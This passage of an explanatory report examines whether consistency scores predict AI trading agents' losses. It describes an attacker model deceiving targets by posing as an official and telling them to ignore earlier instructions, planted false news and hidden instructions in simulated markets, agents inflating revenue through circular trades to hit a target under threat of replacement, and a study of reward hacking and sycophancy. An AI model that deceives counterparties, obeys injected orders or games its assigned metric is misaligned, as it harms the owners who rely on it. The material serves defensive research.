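| Bidding for an item worth 30 to each player | 4.5 to 14.5 | 16.8 to 29.2 | 30 |
| Buying a service that costs the target 40 and is worth 80 to the attacker | 17.9 to 29.1 | 36.8 to 60.3 | 40 |
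| Funding a project that costs 100 and is worth 70 to each player | 14.5 to 21.0 | 30.0 to 70.0 | 40 |

GPT-OSS-120B did worst in all four. It sold the service at an average price below 20, half of what it cost to provide. In the project game, it paid the full 100 for something worth 70 to it, while the attacker paid nothing.

### What the attacker told its targets

The attacker caused most of these losses through its messages. In ultimatum bargaining, it proposed 95 units for itself and 5 for the target, then said that a display fault had swapped the two numbers. In the auction, it posed as an official and said that bids were in units of $10 and that any bid above 3 would count as zero. In the project game, it warned that the system might lose every payment commitment except the first, so the target should commit nearly the whole amount.

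These tactics are deception. Any agent with consistent preferences is right to accept if it believes it will receive 95 units. Repeating the budget task would not reveal this vulnerability to deception, because the agent would still choose more money over less.

Other messages were ordinary hard bargaining. As a buyer, the attacker opened with a low price, mentioned a cheaper supplier, asked for the seller's lowest price and raised its offer in small steps. Against GPT-5.2, it earned 36.8 of the 40 units available in the service game. If every game ended in a sale, GPT-5.2 made a little over 3 units on average, so weak bargaining could account for that result. The other five models sold below cost on average, which weak bargaining alone can't explain.

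Wang and colleagues say that the attacker relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than planted instructions that override the target's own, but their published examples cast doubt on this distinction. In several, the attacker poses as a test administrator or compliance officer and tells the target to ignore its earlier instructions. A target might obey such a message without believing anything about what the deal is worth. The researchers did not ask the targets what they expected to receive, so the results do not show whether a model believed a lie or followed a false order.

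### Why a fixed test missed the weakness

Before the search, the attacker's instructions explained the rules and told it to maximize its own payoff. It earned 20 to 22 of the 40 units available in ultimatum bargaining, or about half. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that all six models could resist exploitation.

That opponent had never claimed that the display was faulty. A fixed test measures how an agent does against whatever behavior the tester included. The search came closer to measuring the worst case because it tried dozens of approaches and kept the one that worked best against a particular target. Adding known attacks to the fixed test helps only if the next adversary uses one of them.

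A trader facing a set of budget choices can pick the most profitable cycle, but an adversary in conversation has far more options because it can invent things that a list of prices and purchases doesn't contain, such as a rule, a deadline or an official.

### Rules written from the losses

The researchers also used the recorded games to protect the targets. They showed the target model the most damaging games and had it write a short list of lessons. They put this list before the model's original instructions and changed nothing else. Each target then played the same attacker again.

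| Target | Profit under attack | Profit with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

With the rules, all six target models made money on average, but none earned half of what an even split would have given them. The rules closed between 36 and 71 percent of the gap between each model's result under attack without them and an even split. The averages do not show whether the models fell short by accepting poor deals or by walking away from many games.

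In the service and project games, the targets' average profits also became positive. In the auction, the attacker had often won the item for 5 or less before, but it no longer did so in any game.

The targets faced the same attacker that produced the recorded games, so these results show that they learned to resist tactics they had already met. An attacker that searched again could find other tactics. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most protected models also did well against such an attacker, though a minority of cases needed further rounds of rules.

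The rules improved the agents' defenses, apparently without changing what they valued. A program that blocks losing trades, like the one suggested earlier, would give similar protection. In ultimatum bargaining, it would reject a share of 5 units no matter what the other side said about the display.

### False news and forced trades

An adversary can deceive an agent without trading with it directly. In *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), researchers planted false news for a stock-trading agent to read. They ran the agent day by day through two months of historical prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of equity and another $10,000 it could borrow.

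Repeated false bad news made the agent sell stocks that were rising. This cost it between $670 and $799 on the stocks with strong trends, and an average of $309 across all six stocks. The attacker could make the agent sell, but whether the sale lost money depended on how the stock's price moved, so the same false news about a falling stock could have saved the agent money.

In a money pump, the trader's gain is the agent's loss, but here the two can differ greatly. The researchers estimate that an attacker who traded just ahead of the agent would earn about $10, though each false item forced about $16,000 of trades and cost less than a cent to write. A single agent is hardly worth attacking, but if a thousand owners ran similar agents that read the same news, the estimate would rise to $10,000. The attacker's profit can only be estimated because the historical prices could not react to the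 agents' trades.

### Shops and simulated markets

In 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, an experiment it called Project Vend. Employees talked the model into giving them discount codes and free items. It bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, the model only promised to keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the staff discount, the model announced it would end the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

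Most of these losses came from weak bargaining and poor arithmetic. Bringing back the discount codes looks more like inconsistency, because the model reversed a decision without learning anything new about its customers. But it was also responding to people who kept asking for discounts, and nobody led it through a fixed cycle of trades.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents and worked with Anthropic on the shop, also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending machine. Its second version includes suppliers who overcharge or mislead the agent. GPT-5.1 paid one supplier before receiving the details of its order, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. The agent was mistaken about whom to trust, which budget tasks don't test because they involve no suppliers.

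Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, also from 2025, put customer agents and business agents in a simulated market. Customer agents strongly favored the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. This resembles the position bias that Buchanan and Foster found in portfolio choices. It may be a real inconsistency, since the order of arrival doesn't change what an offer is worth, but it could also be a sensible way to save time if waiting had drawbacks. In other tests, businesses hid instructions in their messages. Some models sent all their payments to those businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack.

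These models are no longer current, but *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent ones in a simulated coffee market with two farms, two roasters and two retailers. Each model ran one roaster for 90 simulated days, while copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. Every firm tried to maximize its own profit.

| Model running the roaster | Average profit | Gross margin |
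|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $5,040 | 29% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% |
| Fixed set of trading rules | $3,163 | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |

Each average covers only three runs, so the order in the middle of the table is uncertain. The gap between the top two models and the rest is much larger than the variation between runs.

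Bargaining explains part of that gap. Claude Sonnet 5.5 offered farmers an average of 15 percent less than their asking price, compared with 2 to 9 percent less for the other models. Farmers rejected more of its offers but also lowered their prices more for it, and it paid about $4 a kilogram when other models paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues say this advantage came largely at the farms' expense.

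Claude Sonnet 5.5 also ran the farms that gave in, though with less reasoning effort, so the same model gained or lost from bargaining depending on its position in the market. Farmers had only two roasters to sell to, and an owner could not have predicted that weakness from the model's efficiency score.

### Trading in circles to meet a target

Sugiura and colleagues then gave both roasters a target of $20,000 in revenue within 30 days. They told each agent that it would be replaced if it missed the target and that profit was irrelevant. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and one of four models ran its rival.

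When GPT-6 Astra ran both roasters, they made the same kind of deal in all three runs. In one run, each sold the other 30 kilograms of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Payment was due in 90 days, long after the run ended. Each roaster recorded $30,000 of revenue and still had 30 kilograms of coffee, and their debts to each other canceled out.

A roaster pays $1,000 for a kilogram of coffee and sells a kilogram to a shop at the market price of about $17. An observer who sees only coffee and money change hands might infer that the roaster has cyclic preferences, because it seems to prefer the coffee to $1,000 and $17 to the coffee, and it surely prefers $1,000 to $17.

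The trades form a cycle only if recorded revenue is left out of the outcome. The instructions made revenue the agent's only goal, and the exchange added $30,000 of it, so an agent with consistent preferences for revenue would choose the exchange every time.

The agents' behavior changed with the goal and the accounting rules. In a separate experiment, the target was $8,000 of profit. Under simple accounting, a firm could record a profit on an overpriced sale while keeping goods it had overpaid for on the books at full cost. Under stricter accounting, the simulation lowered the recorded value of those overpriced goods at the end of the run. The table shows how many of the three runs had roasters trading in circles at inflated prices.

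| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, simple accounting | Profit target, stricter accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents rarely made the inflated trades when doing so no longer helped them reach their target, as one would expect from agents that pursue a goal consistently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the trades under the same pressure because the revenue would have no economic substance. Adding one sentence to the instructions that either warned of an audit or banned fraud also stopped the trades.

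None of the four causes fits this behavior well. Neither roaster deceived the other or bargained badly, but their owners could still lose money because the target rewarded something other than profit. In one run with the profit target, a roaster refused orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up the overpriced coffee on its books.

A hostile trader could make the loss larger. Suppose it buys 30 kilograms of coffee from an agent at $900 per kilogram and sells the agent 30 kilograms of the same coffee at $1,000 per kilogram. The agent records $27,000 of revenue and meets its target, but its owner is $3,000 poorer. The agent would accept the deal again whenever it received a new revenue target. Nobody has tested this version, but it would work even on an agent with an efficiency score of 1, because the problem is the goal the owner assigned.

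### People who let a trader pump them

Experiments on people come closer to a real money pump, because researchers carried out the trades. The researchers used a well-known inconsistency called preference reversal. For example, many people choose a 90 percent chance of $4 over a 30 percent chance of $13, but put a higher price on the riskier gamble.

If a person will buy or sell the safer gamble at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5, a trader can make three offers.

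| Trader's offer | Why the person accepts | Person's total loss so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the riskier gamble for $5 | It matches the person's price | $5, but holds the riskier gamble |
| Swaps it for the safer gamble, free | The person prefers the safer one | $5, but holds the safer gamble |
| Buys back the safer gamble for $3.50 | It matches the person's price | $1.50, and holds nothing |

The person knows the odds throughout and is never deceived, so the losses come from inconsistent preferences. A budget task might not detect this inconsistency, because it appears only when someone compares a direct choice with stated prices.

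Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien traded against people in this way in 1985. Reversals persisted but involved less money. In 1990, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded repeatedly with the same subjects and found that most of the reversals disappeared after only a few rounds. The subjects could see that they were losing money and faced the same gambles each time, which made the pattern easier to notice than it would be in a busy market.

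In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each game was independent, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the same ruinous split 20 times. A person who had lost 25 units the first time would probably have asked more questions the second time. A language model might learn as quickly if its earlier trades stayed in its context.

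## Training for consistency, and testing whether the static score predicts losses

Written rules made trading agents harder to cheat without changing what they valued. Andrews proposes training inconsistencies out of the model itself, using the same tests that detect them. This would help an agent's owner only if a model that scores better on those tests also loses less money in trade, which remains untested.

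### From a test to a training penalty

In Andrews's procedure, a program generates choice problems, such as budgets at random prices, and the model answers them. The program then computes a penalty from the whole set of answers. The penalty is zero exactly when some utility function could explain them all. For budget tasks, it is one minus the efficiency score, with random prices to rule out exact ties. For stated probabilities, it is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. Researchers can report the penalty as a test result or train the model to lower it. They need no human ratings or correct answers, so new problems are easy to produce.

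Although the money pump index measures money, Andrews avoids using it as the penalty because it can jump when the model's choices barely change. In the earlier lopsided example, the index falls from 33 percent to zero when the agent buys 10.01 tomatoes instead of 10. Training changes a model in small steps, and a penalty that jumps like this provides little information about which step would help.

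The efficiency score avoids the jump, but a small change in spending can remove the penalty without removing a trader's profit. The agent in that example bought 10 units of meat for 10, then 9.9 tomatoes for 19.8, which gives a penalty of only 0.01. If it moved 0.3 of its second-round spending from tomatoes to meat, the penalty would be zero, but the trader who may supply the bundles in any order would still make about 33 percent. An owner could penalize that trader's profit instead, an option Andrews does not discuss. The profit changes without jumps because it is the largest of a fixed list of sums that each vary smoothly with the choices. However, this penalty would also apply to some choices that satisfy GARP.

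### Paraphrases and easy ways to pass

Andrews would write several descriptions of each problem and pool the model's answers, so that contradictions caused by wording count against it.

The descriptions should not all use the same prices, however. Suppose meat and tomatoes both cost 1, and a model with 10 to spend buys only meat under one description and only tomatoes under another. The choices satisfy GARP because the bundles cost the same. If each description has its own random prices, the disagreement can produce a violation.

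Andrews would also vary the setting, from groceries to retirement savings, but would check consistency only within each batch, so the penalty would not make a model keep the same preferences across settings.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a general version of this approach. Training penalizes a model for contradictory answers to related questions. They would keep an ordinary training objective alongside the penalty to prevent trivial solutions. In a budget task, one such solution would be to always spend half the money on each good.

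Andrews warns that even a model that passes for better reasons may have the wrong preferences. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) provides some evidence for this concern. Africa and Mani trained 108 open-weight models to misbehave, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, such as training a model on whichever of its own answers it was most confident in. This generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded), but it generally increased sycophancy, which here meant confirming a user's wrong arithmetic. Sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the method.

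Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens unstable bad behavior but reinforces stable bad behavior. However, much of the improvement also appeared when they trained models on the models' own answers without selecting for consistency. None of the seven methods used GARP. Still, an agent could very consistently accept the other side's estimate of a price.

### Training a forecaster on consistent shoppers

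Training can change a model's economic choices. Buchanan and Foster, for example, trained a model to have a chosen attitude to risk. There is less evidence about training for consistency.

Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, used GARP to generate training data rather than as a penalty. They fine-tuned Chronos-2, an Amazon model that forecasts time series, on the choices of 40,000 artificial shoppers. Each shopper divided a budget among three goods 50 times. The generator drew bundles at random and was designed to keep only those that left the shopper's choices consistent with GARP.

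They then gave the trained model 35 choices by each of 154 people in a real experiment and had it predict the next ones. Its error was 31 percent lower than the original model's for the next choice, and 17 to 18 percent lower over the next 5, 10 or 15. Only 20 of the people satisfied GARP, so the training helped predict people who were not fully consistent. Over the next ten choices, the training made predictions worse for 33 of the 154 people.

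The artificial shoppers' consistency with GARP may not explain the whole result. They also stayed within a budget and tended to buy less of a good when its price rose, as random shoppers would have done. Aguiar and Kashaev report no comparison with a model trained on random shoppers. Their model also predicts other people's purchases rather than making its own, so the experiment cannot show whether such training makes an agent's choices consistent.

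They raise three objections to Andrews's penalty. It could interfere with training in unexpected ways, someone has to decide how heavily to weight it, and the efficiency score may be too sensitive to how researchers measure it.

### Training language models against a bettor

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained language models to avoid bounded Dutch books, which each involve only a few related statements. In the main experiments, each Dutch book compared two of the model's probabilities.

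One kind of pair was a statement and its negation. If a model gives each a 60 percent chance, a bettor can sell it a bet on each and guarantee a profit of 0.1 per unit staked. The other kind was the same question in two formats, such as yes-or-no in Russian and true-or-false in English. If the model gives 70 percent in one and 50 percent in the other, the guaranteed profit is again 0.1. Training penalized the model by the amount of the bettor's profit.

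The first experiment used four runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small Alibaba model. The penalty nearly eliminated the profit a bettor could make from inconsistent probabilities for a statement and its negation, but in half the runs the model became consistent by giving probabilities that didn't track the truth. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this failure. In one, every probability was 50 percent. In the other, the probabilities were extreme and agreed with each other but not with the facts. A bettor who exploits only contradictions can't profit from either.

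The second experiment added a penalty for wrong probabilities on statements whose truth was known. The table compares the original model with averages over ten runs of each kind of training.

| | Original model | Trained on facts only | Trained with both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from the two formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |

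Eight of the ten runs with both penalties met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance. With the truth penalty but not the bettor, the profit from the two formats stayed at 0.137, so the bettor was responsible for the improvement seen with both penalties. The truth penalty alone did reduce the profit from negations to 0.118.

The same settings worked less well on a 7-billion-parameter model. The profit from negations vanished, but accuracy on facts fell to 51 percent in one of four runs. Four later runs with adjusted settings avoided this collapse, but that is too few to establish that the problem is solved.

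Before any of this training, the 7-billion-parameter model looked almost perfectly coherent on the main logical tests. But it was also nearly certain of most of its answers, and a model can pass many such tests by being certain of everything.

### Whether the gains extend to other questions

Some gains extended beyond the trained questions. Dragonevskiy repeated the experiment with Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and tested a Russian wording of negation that had not appeared in training. The profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a version trained without the penalties. On the trained wording, the profit was almost exactly zero, so part of the improvement was specific to that wording.

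In the Qwen runs with both penalties, the model also became more coherent about chains of comparisons, such as A being taller than B and B taller than C, although the bettor had never used such chains. But in the first experiment, probabilities that two statements were both true did not clearly improve.

Models can also become more coherent without being trained for coherence. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to forecast real outcomes and found that its forecasts also contradicted one another less.

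*Reasoning Like an Economist* provides the nearest evidence on whether one-shot training helps with decisions made in sequence. After its economics training, two copies of the model playing each other reached the outcome that game theory predicts in 86 percent of sequential games, up from 79 percent before. In one of the five games, however, the share fell from 65 to 50 percent. These results come from only 20 plays per game. Reaching the predicted outcome against a copy of itself is also a different task for the model from refusing a series of bad trades.

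None of these experiments trained a model on budget choices and then let someone trade with it. According to Rawat, researchers have not even run GARP tests on models trained with newer methods that relax the assumptions of standard preference training.

### When nearly every model scores near 1

A direct way to test whether the score predicts losses is to give many models a budget task, have a trader try to exploit them, and compare their scores with their losses. If most scores fall between 0.99 and 1, as they did for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a model's rank may depend mainly on which prices it happened to receive. A weak correlation would then be little evidence about whether consistency protects an agent.

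Research on people has run into a similar problem. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between subjects. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) found reliabilities between 0.18 and 0.50 for the efficiency score in five published data sets, and they would call 0.75 good. Letting people revise their choices did not make the score more reliable. They tentatively conclude that people differ too little in consistency for the score to separate them.

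The money pump index may be no more reliable than the efficiency score. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, the correlation between two measurements of the same people was near zero for both, compared with 0.30 for the Houtman-Maks index and 0.35 for the minimum cost index. Too little variation between subjects probably doesn't explain the efficiency score's low correlation, since the subjects differed enough from one another. It is more likely low because the score depends only on the most severe violation, so one unusual choice can change it a great deal.

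Low reliability shrinks any correlation that researchers observe, an effect called attenuation. If the errors in the two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the losses).

Suppose the true correlation between consistency and avoiding losses is 0.7, and the reliability is 0.3 for the consistency score and 0.8 for the trading losses. The study would then find a correlation of about 0.7 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or 0.34. With 30 models, it would have less than a 50 percent chance of a statistically significant result. The table shows how many models it would need for an 80 percent chance.

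| Reliability of the score | Correlation the study would find | Models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 38 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 23 |

Models don't get tired, so researchers can test them more to get a more reliable score. If errors are independent, averaging ten batches of budgets raises a reliability of 0.3 to about 0.8. Averaging can't separate models that score exactly 1 in every batch, so those models need a harder test with menus, mixed wordings and at least three goods. Researchers could also use the Dutch-book profit, which had no ceiling problem when Andrews and Sarkar measured it, but it measures beliefs, not preferences.

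### A study of prediction

Nobody appears to have proposed the following study as a whole. It is a synthesis that borrows parts from existing experiments.

The study would use two groups of models. One would contain at least 65 existing models from many developers, because versions of the same model are too similar to count as independent. The other would contain copies of a single open-weight model. Researchers would randomly assign some copies to training with Andrews's penalty and the rest to the same training without it.

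Comparing copies of the same model helps separate the effect of consistency from that of general ability, since more capable models may both score better and trade better. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and forecasting accuracy. Across existing models, researchers can adjust for general ability only with benchmark scores. The copies start out identical, but researchers would still have to check that the penalty had not changed general ability.

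Researchers would measure the static score first. In separate sessions, they would give each agent an account of goods and money, and a trader would offer it trades. The agent could refuse any offer, and a program would carry out the trades it accepted. The trader would start without knowing the agent's preferences, learn from its answers and keep whatever approach earned the most. Dragonevskiy has shown that a small network can learn part of the trader's job. The network at first split its stakes about evenly between real Dutch books and worthless decoys, but ended with 75 percent on the real ones, though nobody told it which were which.

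The main measure would be the money an agent loses on round trips, in which it ends with the same goods it held earlier and less money. This measure doesn't require guessing what the goods are worth to the agent. The trader would practice first, and only later sessions would count. It would also trade with two simple programs. One would have cyclic preferences, and if the trader couldn't take its money, the trader would be too weak for the study. The other would follow a fixed price list and should lose nothing.

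The main comparison would use the same goods in both tests and a trader who makes no false claims, because these conditions are the most favorable to the owner's inference. Further runs would change one condition at a time.

| Condition | Main comparison | Further run |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Same wording in both tests | Trader chooses the wording |
| Temperature | 0 in both tests | Each model's default |
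| Context length | Short | Long, with irrelevant history |
| Memory | Current holdings only | Full record of past trades |
| Trader's messages | True statements only | Anything, including lies |

If the score predicts losses in the main comparison but not in one of the further runs, that run shows a limit on how far an owner can rely on the score.

Researchers would also sort each loss by cause, by replaying the trade with one thing changed.

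| Replay | Likely cause if the agent now usually refuses |
|---|---|
| Same offer and context, many new answers | Random sampling |
| Facts corrected | Deception or a mistaken belief |
| Wording of the earlier trade restored | Framing |
| Fresh copy with the same holdings and current facts | Drift or another effect of the history |

If the agent still accepts in every replay, cyclic preferences become the most likely explanation. Weak bargaining, which doesn't necessarily leave the agent worse off, would need a separate measure.

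### Which results would count

The inference would gain support if models with higher scores lost less on round trips after adjusting for general ability, and if the copies trained for consistency lost less than the other copies. The second result would be stronger evidence because random assignment makes other differences between the copies an unlikely explanation.

An owner who wants a guarantee needs evidence that models with a static score of 1 don't lose money to the trader, as well as a correlation between scores and losses. If such a model completed 300 independent sessions without a loss, its true rate of losing sessions could still be as high as about 1 percent, and a better trader might cause greater losses.

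A single model would refute the guarantee if it scored perfectly in repeated tests but, on round trips, kept losing money to the honest trader in the main comparison. The score might still predict average losses across other models. If the training raised scores without reducing losses, that would count against using the penalty to protect agents, and would suggest that the models had learned to pass the test but not to trade safely.

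High scorers might also resist the honest trader but lose heavily to one who lies. The score would then measure one weakness well but would not reliably show which agent is safe to deploy. If low scorers lost nothing once they could see their past trades, the owner would do better to keep a good log than to pay for consistency training. A near-zero correlation between score and losses would refute the inference from one to the other only if the study had first shown that its scores reliably distinguished the models.
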